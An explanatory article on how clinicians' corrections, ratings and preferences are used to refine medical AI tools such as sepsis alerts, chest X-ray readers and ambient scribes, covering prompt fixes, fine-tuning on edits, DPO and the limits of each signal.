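# Clinicians' feedback in improving medical AI tools, and how its effects are measured

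## Clinical AI tools and the clinicians who help improve them

Clinical AI tools are computer programs that apply patterns learned from data to patient care. Some estimate a patient's risk of a complication, some look for disease in scans, and others write or check text. Most of their users are clinicians, people who treat patients professionally, including doctors, nurses, and the clinical officers who provide much of the primary care in countries such as Kenya.

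When clinicians notice that a tool has got something wrong, they delete a sentence from a draft, dismiss an alert, give an answer a low rating or write to the supplier. Any such signal about a tool's output counts as expert feedback if developers can use it to change the tool. A refinement is a change they make in response, ranging from rewording an instruction or raising the threshold for an alert to retraining the underlying model.

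### Four kinds of tool

A risk prediction model turns the data in a patient's record into a number. The Epic Sepsis Model, from the US health-records company Epic Systems, gives patients in emergency departments and on wards a score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes. The score estimates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and staff receive an alert when it passes a threshold. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated that version in 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one system would have needed a threshold of 14 and another 37. At those settings, only 13% to 26% of the flagged encounters involved sepsis, so most alerts were false,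 which gave the staff who answered them reason to complain.

Image-reading AI tools look for signs of disease in X-rays and other scans. At the Hospital Israelita Albert Einstein in São Paulo, emergency doctors often had to act on a chest X-ray before a radiologist had seen it. Under pressure, they would usually find the pneumonia they were looking for, but they could miss a nodule or a collapsed lung. In *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, Monnaka, Andrade-Silva and colleagues (2026) describe the hospital's pilot of a commercial tool that fetches each X-ray from the image archive, analyses it and sends a notification back to the archive. The pictures the tool generated confused clinicians and technicians who had received no training, a problem unrelated to the tool's accuracy.

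Documentation assistants, also called ambient scribes, draft the clinical note from a recording of the visit. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* describes their use in Stanford's emergency department, where a doctor records the conversation on a phone and the software fills in four parts of the note within minutes: the history, the examination, the results, and the assessment and plan. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) describes the stages of the process. A microphone turns sound into digital data, speech recognition turns the data into a transcript, and further software labels who said what. A language model, a program that generates text, then turns the transcript into a note. Each stage works only from the output of the one before, so an early mistake can carry through to the draft.

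The fourth kind, the language-model adviser, comments on the clinical decision itself. AI Consult, used at the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health, checks what a clinician enters in the record during a visit and warns of possible mistakes in diagnosis or treatment.

### Base models, prompts and fine-tuning

Few hospitals could afford to build a language model from scratch, so documentation assistants and advisers usually rely on a base model, a general-purpose language model that often comes from another company. Its behaviour depends on a vast set of numbers called weights, which training gradually adjusts until the model is good at predicting how a piece of text continues. The trained model can write many kinds of text, from poems to discharge letters. Singapore General Hospital built its own documentation assistant, Note Buddy, on OpenAI's GPT-4o. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians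 and Patients* reports that Note Buddy relied on GPT-4o's existing command of several languages, with no further training.

The prompt, a set of written instructions given to a general model with the transcript, is largely what makes it produce a clinical note. A prompt might list the note's headings and forbid any statement that the conversation does not support. Rewording it takes minutes and doesn't change the model's weights, and clinicians can do it themselves. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes* reports a palliative-care pilot in which trainee doctors judged each draft for accuracy, organization and usefulness, then edited the prompt before the next visit. The results were mixed, and the pilot was too small and too short to show whether the notes got better.

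Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on chosen examples, which changes the model's weights. A developer might use several thousand transcripts, each paired with a note that a clinician considered good. Developers can train a model on such judgements in several ways. Models other than language models can also be fine-tuned. All four health systems in the sepsis study had the model fine-tuned on records of their own past patients before they switched it on.

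When a developer builds a tool on a base model rented from a supplier, the tool may get better or worse after the supplier updates the model, without any input from clinicians.

### One round of improvement

The following case is invented but close to real ones. A woman of 41 sees her family doctor about tiredness. She mentions that her father has type 2 diabetes and that she worries about developing it too. The AI documentation assistant drafts a note that lists type 2 diabetes among her own illnesses. If the error isn't corrected, it could affect her prescriptions, referrals and insurance forms for years.

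The doctor spots the error, deletes it and signs the corrected note. She or he also types in the feedback box that the patient's father has diabetes, not the patient.

A developer now has to find where the error arose. Speech recognition could have dropped the words "my father". If the father had been in the room and spoken for himself, the software could have labelled his voice as the patient's. Or the model could have made the error when it wrote the note from a correct transcript. The developer opens the stored transcript and finds the sentence intact, with the right speaker beside it. But the prompt tells the model to list every condition the patient mentions under medical history, and following this caused the error. The developer rewrites the instruction to put the patient's own illnesses under medical history and those of relatives under family history.

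A new prompt can break things that used to work, so the developer runs the old and new versions on the same 200 recorded visits. These are held-out cases, meaning that nobody looked at them while working on the fix. Suppose that a relative's illness comes up in 60 of them. The old version assigns it to the patient in nine visits, and the new version does so in two. But in three visits where patient and parent have the same disease, the new version records it only under family history and omits the patient's own diagnosis, which the old version never did. A missing diagnosis may well be more dangerous than an extra one, so the developer changes the prompt again and repeats the test, preferably on fresh visits, since the first 200 have now shaped the fix. Once the result holds up, the developer releases the new version to clinics and begins to receive their comments on it. One such cycle of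 collecting feedback, changing the tool and measuring it again is called a round.

Clinician feedback helped improve Hyperscribe, a documentation assistant from the US company Canvas Medical. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, quote a clinician who found a draft nearly perfect except that it attributed her father's psychiatric problems to the patient. The team traced the error to vague wording about speakers in one of the tool's prompts. They rewrote the prompt to distinguish patient, clinician and family, and switched to a speech-recognition supplier whose model distinguished speakers better. Of 107 user comments over about three months, eight concerned this type of error, and the number dropped to two after the changes.

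Those are small numbers. The team made both changes, so it is impossible to tell from the drop which of them helped, and complaints can also fall because people tire of complaining. Shah and colleagues report that comments in general kept coming and that a growing share were favourable, which partly addresses the last point. The company also runs each candidate version on a bank of 823 cases before release and compares its scores with those of earlier versions. Clinicians who reviewed drafts from that bank found an error similar to the father's-illness error, in which a doctor's anecdote about their own life was recorded as the patient's history. The prompt in the invented case would not prevent this error because it mentions only relatives.

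Other products have the same problem. For *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, who used a different assistant. The clinicians described one draft that recorded a spouse's transplant status as the patient's, and another that included a conversation about someone else's chemotherapy orders because a nurse had come into the room to discuss them. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners, 38% of the 141 who used such tools reported more errors in certain consultations, such as those with several patients or carers in the room.

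### Approval and labelling are different jobs

The doctor in the invented case did two things, and only one of them could improve the tool. The doctor approved a single output before use by deleting the line and signing the note. Hospitals generally require this approval, and Kuhn stresses that clinicians remain responsible for the notes they sign, whatever software wrote the draft. Approval protects one patient from one error, so if the doctor had stopped there and nobody had collected the deletion, the tool would have made the same error for the next patient with a diabetic father.

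The two jobs can overlap when a developer collects the edits. Clinicians at Included Health, a US telehealth company, must review and edit every draft, and the company then judges the tool against the signed notes, which it treats as correct. *A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden* (2025) reports that the drafts' account of the present illness was on average 4% longer than the clinicians' final text. This comparison provides some feedback, but a difference in length is a poor guide to whether the drafts were correct.

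Labelling, unlike feedback, usually happens before a tool exists. To build an image reader, radiologists may go through thousands of X-rays and mark which ones show a collapsed lung, and the model learns from these marks as the right answers. Feedback covers only cases in which a working tool produced something and a clinician noticed a fault or a merit in it, so it is a much less even sample of medical cases. Corrections can still become labels later if a developer saves them and uses them as examples for fine-tuning.

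### When designers consult clinicians

For much of the field's history, designers consulted clinicians late. A 2022 systematic review covered 45 articles published since 2015, 24 of them by teams describing tools they had designed. In 19 of those 24, the designers consulted clinicians mostly in the later stages, including 12 that reported no feedback until the design work was over. In the other five, designers consulted clinicians throughout, which the reviewers defined as at least three times.

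Rambach, Gleim and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, examined 37 studies and found that continuous involvement across several phases of a project was still the exception. Doctors took part in nearly all the projects, nurses in many, and therapists occasionally. Clinicians mostly helped to choose variables, annotate data and shape how a tool explains its results, while developers chose the model. Rambach and colleagues add that published accounts often lack detail, so some involvement may have gone unrecorded. Most cancer-care staff interviewed for *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI* similarly reported having had little say in the design of the tools they used, though one met regularly with a company's product developers.

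Consulting clinicians late is less of a drawback than it once was, at least for some tools. Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018 and the revised one in 2022, whereas the Hyperscribe team fixed its prompt within a single release cycle. A complaint made long after launch can still change the tool when the fault is in a few lines of instructions, but it is far less likely to change what the tool is for.

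Clinicians' feedback can be judged by whether it improves the tool, whether it improves care, and whether the tool's behaviour agrees with the values of everyone it affects, which is called value alignment. One way to measure improvement in the tool is to count misplaced illnesses before and after a fix. Measuring improvement in care requires data on what clinicians did and what happened to their patients, because a more accurate note may not change the treatment. Value alignment is a separate concern because of the reasons clinicians edit drafts. Of the 30 clinicians whom Guo and colleagues interviewed, 25 talked about editing drafts to meet the demands of billing, the law or the evidence. A tool refined on such edits may suit clinicians and their employers without suiting patients, who may read the note and pay the bill but gave no feedback.

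## What a clinician's correction or rating tells developers

Clinicians give some feedback on a tool's output in the course of ordinary work, such as when a doctor edits a note before signing it. Other feedback takes extra effort, and busy clinicians will often skip it. Developers can also learn more from some kinds of feedback than from others.

| Signal | What it is | What a developer can learn | What stays hidden |
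|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | A change to a draft before the clinician signs or sends it | The exact words the clinician replaced, and with what | The reason for the change |
| Thumbs up or down | A one-click rating of a whole output | Whether the clinician was satisfied | Which part was good or bad |
| Choice between two outputs | A judgement of which of two answers to the same case is better | How the two rank | Whether either was good enough to use |
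| Rubric | A list of weighted criteria, usually written by clinicians, for scoring an answer to one particular case | Which criteria the answer met | Faults that the rubric's writers did not foresee |
| Free-text report | A description of a problem in the clinician's own words | What went wrong, and often why it matters | How common the problem is, since many who meet it never write |
| Response to an alert | Acceptance or dismissal of a warning | Whether staff acted on it | Whether the warning was correct |

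In the invented case above, the doctor who deleted type 2 diabetes from a patient's history gave two of these signals at once. The developer could not have known from the deletion alone whether the patient didn't have the disease or the doctor merely thought it irrelevant to the visit, but could tell from the comment in the feedback box.

Responses to alerts are particularly easy to misread. At the settings that Wong and colleagues examined, at least 74% of alerts from Epic's sepsis model were false, so a nurse who dismissed every alert without reading it would have been right at least that often. A dismissal therefore gives the developer very little new information unless the nurse looked at the patient first. At the same settings, the model missed 40% of sepsis cases. Clinicians can't respond to an alert that never appeared, so their responses don't record these misses, which are probably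 more dangerous than the false alerts.

A doctor's acceptance of an AI finding is also weak evidence that the tool is accurate, because it may depend more on the doctor's temperament. For *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 11 radiologists and 10 AI experts, mainly in Thailand, about tools that look for disease in chest X-rays. One radiologist said that some doctors accept a finding even when it is wrong because they are afraid to argue with the AI, while doctors who strongly trust themselves may see no need for the AI.

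### What radiologists want to be able to report

All 11 radiologists had used such tools for four years, and they read an average of about 31 chest X-rays a day. They complained that the tools kept making the same obvious mistakes. The tools mistook nipple shadows, electrocardiogram leads or bone artefacts for disease, and the radiologists had no easy way to stop this. They asked for a way to mark a finding as right or wrong while reading the image, show where the error was and perhaps add a short comment.

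The AI experts agreed that feedback was essential but thought a bare "right" or "wrong" was of little use. Suppose a tool marks a nodule in the left lung and the radiologist clicks "wrong". The marked spot may be only a nipple shadow, there may be a nodule some distance from the highlighted area, or the tool may have found the nodule correctly but missed a collapsed lung on the other side. A developer would need a different remedy for each error, but the click is the same for all three. The experts wanted clinicians to name the type of error, the part of the body and the likely cause.

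Detailed feedback takes time, and one expert pointed out that one extra click becomes 100 for a doctor who repeats the task 100 times. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong propose a compromise in which the radiologist gives a one-click verdict and can choose whether to mark the location or write a comment. This seems sensible, but the detailed reports would then come from radiologists who have time to write them, and they may not be typical of the tool's users. The interviews are evidence of what people would like, but nobody in the study tried a feedback button. The researchers also showed no common example, so the participants may have had different tools in mind.

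### Why silence is ambiguous

A doctor may sign a draft without changing a word because the draft was good, because they skimmed it at the end of a long clinic, or because they saw a small error and decided it wasn't worth fixing.

Drafts that clinicians leave unedited may often contain errors. Kuhn cites a study in which 70% of AI-drafted notes contained at least one error. If error rates are usually close to that, a clinician who edits almost no drafts is probably not checking closely, although some of the errors may be trivial. Even careful checking misses some errors. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. It adds that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reader has to notice what is missing. A developer who treats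 unedited drafts as approved will therefore tend to overrate drafts that omit information.

Clinicians also differ a good deal in how much they edit. Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, found a small group who changed very little and another group who edited heavily. They suggest that time pressure, familiarity with the system and personal preference may all play a part. If so, ranking drafts by how little clinicians changed them may reflect differences between clinicians more than the quality of the drafts.

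A doctor can also ignore a draft and write from scratch, which leaves no edit to study. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots made little use of AI-drafted replies to patients. One likely reason, given in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), is that editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply.

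To find out whether a lack of edits means a draft was accurate, a developer could ask clinicians to compare a random sample of unedited drafts with the recordings and count the errors that the signing doctors left in. Studies that examine only edited notes can't answer this question, however many notes they include.

### What edits show, and the reasons they hide

Edits are the most detailed of the signals that require no extra work from clinicians, and some show directly what went wrong. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes an assistant that, when used in Dutch, turned the stomach medicine pantoprazole into *plantenzorg* ("plant care") and the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient reported no fun. A developer who saw corrections to these errors would know to check the speech recognition.

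*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 edited notes by 73 clinicians in 33 specialties and divided the changes into 713 units of one or more sentences. Tests, procedures and orders came up in 40.0% of the units, symptoms in 30.3%, medications in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%. Swaps between everyday and medical language came up in only 7.2%, so clinicians were mostly changing the notes' medical content rather than their wording. Classifying the edits took judgement, and the eight trained coders reached only moderate agreement, with a kappa of 0.568, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

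Knowing what clinicians changed doesn't tell developers why they changed it. When Guo and colleagues interviewed 30 clinicians at Irvine, 17 talked about editing to protect the accuracy of the record. More of them mentioned billing, legal or evidential demands (25), or wanted the note to read more professionally and be quicker to review (26).

Clinicians can make the same edit for different reasons. Suppose a doctor changes "neuropathy due to diabetes" to "neuropathy likely due to diabetes". The doctor may have said "possibly" during the visit and the model dropped it, as one clinician in the interviews complained. The remedy then is to make the model keep such words. Or the doctor may have sounded certain during the visit and softened the claim afterwards for legal protection, as another clinician did by writing "low suspicion for lupus" to mean that it wasn't lupus. *Examine Clinicians'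 Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that when clinicians replaced words in a draft, they added such qualifications more often than they removed them. Making the model hedge more in response would be right if it had been dropping doctors' spoken qualifications, but if doctors were adding them for legal protection, it would build that habit into everybody's notes.

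An edit also doesn't prove that the draft was worse. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) reports simulated consultations in which doctors reviewed notes and patient messages written by Google's g-AMIE system or by clinicians. Overall, the doctors saw a clinically significant reason to edit the note in 40% of instances, but an independent panel that compared edited and unedited notes found no statistically significant improvement in the diagnoses or treatment plans. Many of the edits shortened the text, which may well have helped readers without improving the diagnosis.

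### Breaking an edited note into single changes

Researchers often summarize edits by edit distance, a count of the changes that turn one text into another. It is easy to calculate but not very informative. Turning three paragraphs into bullet points produces a much larger distance than deleting the word "no" from "no chest pain", even though the reformatting changes nothing about the patient's care.

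*Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) starts from the clinician's reasons instead. Its basic unit is the atomic edit, the smallest text change that comes from a single intention. A doctor who reformats a note as bullet points and replaces "antibiotics" with "vancomycin" has made two atomic edits, even though the reformatting touches every line. The paper then sorts the edits in three ways.

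A clinical edit changes the medical content. It may correct a fact, add missing information, remove inessential information, make a vague term specific or change how certain a statement sounds. A non-clinical edit changes only the format, order or style.

Clinical edits are either grounded or ungrounded. An edit is grounded if the information that the model received supports it, as when a doctor adds a symptom that the patient mentioned and the draft left out. It is ungrounded if the doctor drew on something else. Ungrounded edits are often accurate, because the doctor has information from examining the patient, reading the chart and speaking to colleagues that the model did not receive.

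An edit can be global, meaning most clinicians would make it to the same draft, or personal, meaning it reflects the habits of one clinician or a local group. Most personal edits are non-clinical, such as swapping in preferred abbreviations, but how much to hedge a diagnosis can also be a matter of personal style.

In this scheme, feedback is actionable if it shows something the model could have done better with the information it had. Grounded, global edits are the clearest example.

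### How a correct edit can teach a model to invent

In another invented case, a man of 58 sees his doctor about tiredness, and the doctor orders a blood count. Working from the recording, the assistant drafts a note that says the cause is unclear and the doctor has ordered a test. The result arrives that afternoon, before the doctor has signed the note. It shows a haemoglobin of 9.1 grams per decilitre, well below normal, and the doctor improves the note by changing the assessment to "anaemia, haemoglobin 9.1".

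Now suppose the developer fine-tunes the model on this visit. Training makes the model more likely to write the edited note when given that transcript. But the number 9.1 isn't in the transcript and can't be inferred from it. Over thousands of such pairs, the model can learn that notes about tired patients tend to contain a haemoglobin value and that the value tends to be low. It may then write a plausible low haemoglobin for a tired patient who has never had the test.

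When a doctor adds a test result to an AI-drafted note, the signed note doesn't show whether the model had access to that result. If the patient read it aloud from his phone and the draft left it out, training on the correction is useful because the model could have found the number in the transcript. The doctor would type the same words if the model had never received the result, so developers have to compare each edit with the model's input to tell the two cases apart.

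Ungrounded edits are common. Jeong and colleagues analysed 30,000 real visits, from more than 50 specialties, in which clinicians had edited the assessment and plan that a commercial assistant drafted. They estimate that more than 45% of these notes contained at least one ungrounded edit. A language model instructed to classify edits flagged 57% of the notes. One author then checked 20 visits by hand and found that the language model was right in 80% of cases, and multiplying the two figures gives 45.6%. With only 20 checks, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a third to a half. It could also be higher, since the calculation doesn't account for notes that the language model missed.

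The interviews at Irvine suggest why such edits are so frequent. When a patient points to a rash, the recording doesn't capture where it is. Some doctors there now say "right arm" aloud so that the recording includes the location, or describe a physical examination as they perform it.

### Training on raw and filtered edits

Datasets of real clinician edits aren't publicly available, so Jeong and colleagues built a partly artificial set from 5,821 hospital admissions in MIMIC-III, a public database of patient records. Three small models (Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, each with 4 billion to 8 billion weights) used the earlier notes to draft the part of the discharge summary that describes what happened during the stay. A much stronger model, GPT-5.5, then edited the drafts in place of a clinician. It changed first the content and then the style of each draft to match the summary that a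 real clinician had written for that patient.

The edits were simulated, but the facts they added came from real summaries. Those summaries included things the clinicians knew that weren't in the earlier notes, so the edits often added facts the notes didn't support, much as real edits do. Nurse practitioners with hospital experience reviewed 25 of the simulated edits and judged all of them reasonable.

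The researchers fine-tuned each model on the edited summaries and, separately, on a filtered version in which GPT-5.5 had tagged each individual edit and undone the ungrounded ones. The table gives results for two of the models. Agreement is the overlap in medical terms with the clinician's own summary, from 0 to 1, after removing details that the earlier notes didn't support. Accuracy rates how faithful the summary is to those notes, from 1 to 5.

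| Model | Training | Agreement with clinicians | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | None | 0.229 | 2.32 |
| Gemma 3 | Raw edits | 0.359 | 2.14 |
| Gemma 3 | Grounded edits only | 0.355 | 3.16 |
| Qwen 2.5 | None | 0.253 | 3.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Raw edits | 0.380 | 1.94 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Grounded edits only | 0.371 | 3.32 |

Training on raw edits made Gemma and Qwen write more like clinicians but less accurately. The same happened with Llama 3.1, whose agreement with clinicians' writing rose from 0.290 to 0.363 while its accuracy fell from 2.92 to 1.95. A developer who measured only agreement would have counted all three as successes. Filtering the edits kept nearly all of the gain in agreement for Gemma and Qwen, restored Qwen's accuracy almost completely, and left Gemma more accurate than before any training.

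The best evidence that the ungrounded edits reduced accuracy is a further experiment with Qwen, in which the researchers removed different shares of them at random. Accuracy was 1.94 with none removed, 2.21 with 30% removed, 2.40 with half, 2.72 with three quarters and 3.32 with all of them removed, while agreement with clinicians hardly changed. Such a steady improvement is hard to explain any other way. Length might account for part of the lost accuracy, since longer summaries have more room for mistakes and the model trained on raw edits wrote 280 words on average, against 109 before training, though the model trained on grounded edits wrote 220 words and was almost as accurate as the original.

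The models also became less faithful to the notes when they trained on summaries that clinicians had written without an AI draft. So the problem arises whenever a developer trains a model to reproduce text by someone with knowledge the model lacked, not only when clinicians edit AI drafts.

As a check on the automatic scores, eight nurse practitioners compared the untrained model's summaries with those of the trained models for 10 admissions. They saw the summaries in random order, without knowing which model wrote each one, and judged only how well the earlier notes supported them. Three people rated each pair. The untrained model was rated better than the one trained on raw edits in eight of the 10 admissions. Compared with the model trained on grounded edits, it was rated better in one, worse in three and tied in six. These results are consistent with the automatic scores, but the sample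 is very small, and in three of the 30 comparisons the raters split three ways, which the researchers counted as a tie.

### Where the sorting is weak

The method depends on a tagger that can tell different kinds of edits apart. GPT-5.5 agreed with clinicians 75% to 80% of the time on whether an edit was grounded, depending on which model wrote the draft. When Claude Opus 4.8 tagged and filtered the edits instead, training still did less harm than training on raw edits, but Qwen's accuracy recovered only to 2.85.

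GPT-5.5 agreed with experts about whether an edit was global or personal on 13 of 25 edits (52%). That is about what chance would produce, since the sample was almost evenly divided between the two. The experts were unanimous on only 16 of the 25, which suggests that the distinction is unclear as well as hard for software to detect. Removing the supposedly personal edits along with the ungrounded ones had mixed results. Qwen and Llama stuck more closely to the notes but gained less in agreement with clinicians, so the filter probably removed some useful corrections. In the nurse practitioners' comparison, the model trained this way did better than the untrained one in five admissions and worse in four.

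The test itself has other limits. GPT-5.5 simulated the edits, and real clinicians in a hurry may edit differently. The experiment covered one type of document and three models far smaller than the best ones of 2026. MIMIC-III may also lack some notes that the clinicians had, which would make certain facts look ungrounded when they weren't.

Five of the six authors list an affiliation with Abridge, the company whose assistant the Irvine clinicians used, and the sixth acknowledges research support from it. These ties matter most for the 45% estimate, because the data from the 30,000 visits are proprietary and outsiders can't check them. The training results are easier to trust, since other researchers can access MIMIC-III and repeat the experiment. The main finding is also awkward for a company that collects edits, because it means much of what it collects could do harm if used unchanged.

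An ungrounded edit can still be useful to a developer, though not as a training example. If doctors keep adding laboratory results by hand, the assistant probably needs access to them. Several of the clinicians at Irvine asked for similar access, so that the tool could use the patient's health record as well as the conversation during the visit.

Filtering for grounded and global edits also doesn't screen for why a clinician made an edit. One Irvine clinician described adding the options discussed with a patient, including those they decided against, because more detail in the note justifies a higher charge. This edit is grounded if the recording contains that discussion, and it could easily count as global because many American doctors paid under the same rules would make it too. If it passed both filters, the model would learn to write notes that support larger bills.

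## What developers change in response to feedback

Developers can often address a complaint without changing the model. Feedback may lead them to change the interface, the alert threshold, the prompt, the examples stored with the prompt, the predictors in a risk model or the model's weights. This list runs roughly from easiest to hardest to undo, and it usually makes sense to start with the changes that are easiest to undo.

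### From the interface to the weights

An interface change alters how clinicians see the tool's output or respond to it, but not the output itself. Ratings are little help, since a thumbs down doesn't show that a doctor misread a picture. The developer needs to watch people use the tool or read their accounts of what confused them. The main danger is that clinicians stop noticing something important, for instance when a warning moves from a pop-up to a side panel. Interface changes can also distort later feedback. If a developer adds the one-click error button that radiologists have asked for, reported errors will jump even though the tool is no worse.

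Developers can move an alert threshold by changing one number, but to choose that number well they need data that complaints about false alerts don't contain. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis. At a threshold of 20, the tool flags 160 patients, of whom 35 have sepsis. At 30, it flags 80 patients, of whom 25 have sepsis. Raising the threshold from 20 to 30 cuts false alerts from 125 to 55 but increases missed cases from 15 to 25. To count the missed cases, the developer needs follow-up data on patients the tool didn't flag.

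To fix a prompt, developers usually need a written comment and the stored transcript. The fix can make other notes worse, as in the invented diabetes case. A new instruction may also fail to help. In *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) added two blocks of clinical guidance to the prompt of a model that recommends infertility treatment. The model's average accuracy over three decisions fell from 76.7% to 75.0%.

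Many language-model tools also store good answers and include a few in the prompt as examples. Clinicians have to write or approve each example in full. The model may copy a detail from an example into another patient's note, and examples from one specialty can make every note more like that specialty's notes. A bad example is easy to remove once somebody has found it.

Clinicians who object to a risk model tend to object to its predictors, the facts about a patient that the model combines into a score. They may know that staff record one of the predictors only after the diagnosis, or that an important one is missing. When developers change a predictor, they have to refit the model, which changes the influence of all the others, and the old threshold may not suit the new scores.

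Changing a language model's weights takes the most feedback, often thousands of examples, and has the least predictable effects. A developer who saved the old weights can restore them, but can't remove one bad lesson and keep the rest, because training spreads each lesson across a vast number of weights.

### Fine-tuning on corrected outputs

In the invented case of the woman whose father had diabetes, the developer could pair the transcript with the doctor's corrected note. Training then works through the note one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

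1. The model receives the transcript and the corrected note up to some point, say the heading under which diabetes belongs.
2. It gives a probability to every possible next token. Perhaps "Medical" gets 0.7 and "Family" gets 0.2.
3. The training program calculates the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the token in the doctor's version. For "Family" that is −log 0.2, or 1.61.
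4. The program nudges each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. If "Family" later gets a probability of 0.6, the loss is down to 0.51.

The program repeats this for every token of every note. It treats the whole corrected note as right, including the doctor's preferred abbreviations and any ungrounded edits. Doctors leave most of a typical draft unchanged, so the words they corrected make up only a small part of the total loss. The training data also omits the sentence that the doctor deleted.

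### Learning from preferences

Preference training uses the rejected answer as well as the better one. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for departing too far from its earlier behaviour. Christiano and colleagues used this approach in 2017, and Ouyang and colleagues applied it to instruction-following language models in 2022. *MedLLM* (2026) lists HuatuoGPT-II, from 2024, among the early medical models to use preference training.

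Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no reward model. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that a clinician prefers answer A to answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)). The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 0.5 chance of being preferred.

If training maximizes the score minus β times the drift from the original model, then for the best possible model r(A) = β log( p(A) / p₀(A) ) + c, where c is the same for every answer to a given question. Subtracting one score from the other removes c. The difference in scores therefore depends only on probabilities that the developer can calculate, and the loss for one pair is minus the logarithm of the chance of the choice that the clinician made:

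loss = −log σ( β log( p(A) / p₀(A) ) − β log( p(B) / p₀(B) ) )

The clinician preferred answer A and rejected answer B. The model in training gives answer A to the question with probability p(A), and the reference model gives it with probability p₀(A); p(B) and p₀(B) are the corresponding probabilities for answer B. The reference model is a frozen copy from before preference training, typically one that has already had ordinary fine-tuning, according to *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models* (2026). The developer sets β, a positive number, and higher values keep the model closer to the reference. Training lowers the average loss over all the answer pairs.

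For example, a parent asks what to do about a three-week-old baby with a temperature of 38.6°C. Answer A is to go to an emergency department now. Answer B is to give paracetamol and see a doctor if the fever lasts two days. The clinician prefers A, because fever at that age may be the only sign of a serious infection. The probability of any exact answer is tiny, so the table gives log probabilities, and β is set to 0.1.

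| | log p(A) | log p(B) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −42 | −40 | 0.69 |
| After training, good result | −37 | −50 | 0.20 |
| After training, bad result | −44 | −59 | 0.17 |

At the start the two models are identical, so the loss is −log σ(0), or 0.69, even though the dangerous answer is about seven times as likely as the safe one. In the good result, log p(A) has risen by 5 and log p(B) has fallen by 10, so the loss is −log σ(0.1 × 15), or 0.20. The loss is even lower in the bad result, but the safe answer is less likely than before training. The loss depends only on the gap between the two changes, so training can lower it by making both answers less likely, as long as log p(B) falls further. The lost probability goes to other answers, which no clinician has compared.

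A choice between two whole answers also doesn't show which words decided it. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026) compared training methods for medical models that handle both images and text. Standard DPO put the least reward on the phrases that determine whether an answer is clinically correct. When the researchers used reference texts as the preferred answers, the model learned to tell them from the rejected answers by their style, without becoming more clinically accurate. A developer who pairs each signed note with the AI draft it replaced could well have the same problem, because clinicians edit for style as well as content. The paper's method, which rewards individual phrases, did better than standard DPO on both models tested.

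### How much clinicians' preferences have added

Many of the preferences used in medical AI research don't come from clinicians. *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation* (2026) distinguishes preference pairs that people label by hand from pairs that rules or automatic scorers produce in bulk. *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems* (2025) used doctors' original replies to patients as the rejected answers, and the same replies rewritten in a more soothing tone as the preferred ones.

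*MentalHospital* (2026), a simulated psychiatric service for testing AI models, includes MentalEval, a model that rates consultations. When MentalEval's confidence was low, a clinician looked at five candidate ratings, each with reasons, and picked the one that best matched the quality of the consultation. The researchers then built DPO pairs from these picks. This seems a sensible use of clinicians' scarce time, since they judge only the low-confidence cases.

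To measure what clinicians' choices add, a developer would have to train the same model twice on the same cases, once with clinicians' choices and once with an automatic scorer's. Such comparisons are hard to find. Studies comparing DPO with ordinary fine-tuning are more common, and they give little reason to assume that DPO helps. *MedLLM* reports that in a very small medical model, with about 100 million weights, DPO greatly widened the gap in probability between right and wrong answers but hardly changed how many questions the model got right.

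Liu and colleagues had a worse result with DPO, using more than 8,000 treatment records from a Chinese hospital. After fine-tuning, the model's initial diagnosis at least partly matched the doctors' in 87% of cases. When they applied DPO to the fine-tuned model, that figure fell to 41%, although the model's accuracy in choosing treatments rose slightly, from 73.8% to 75.0%.

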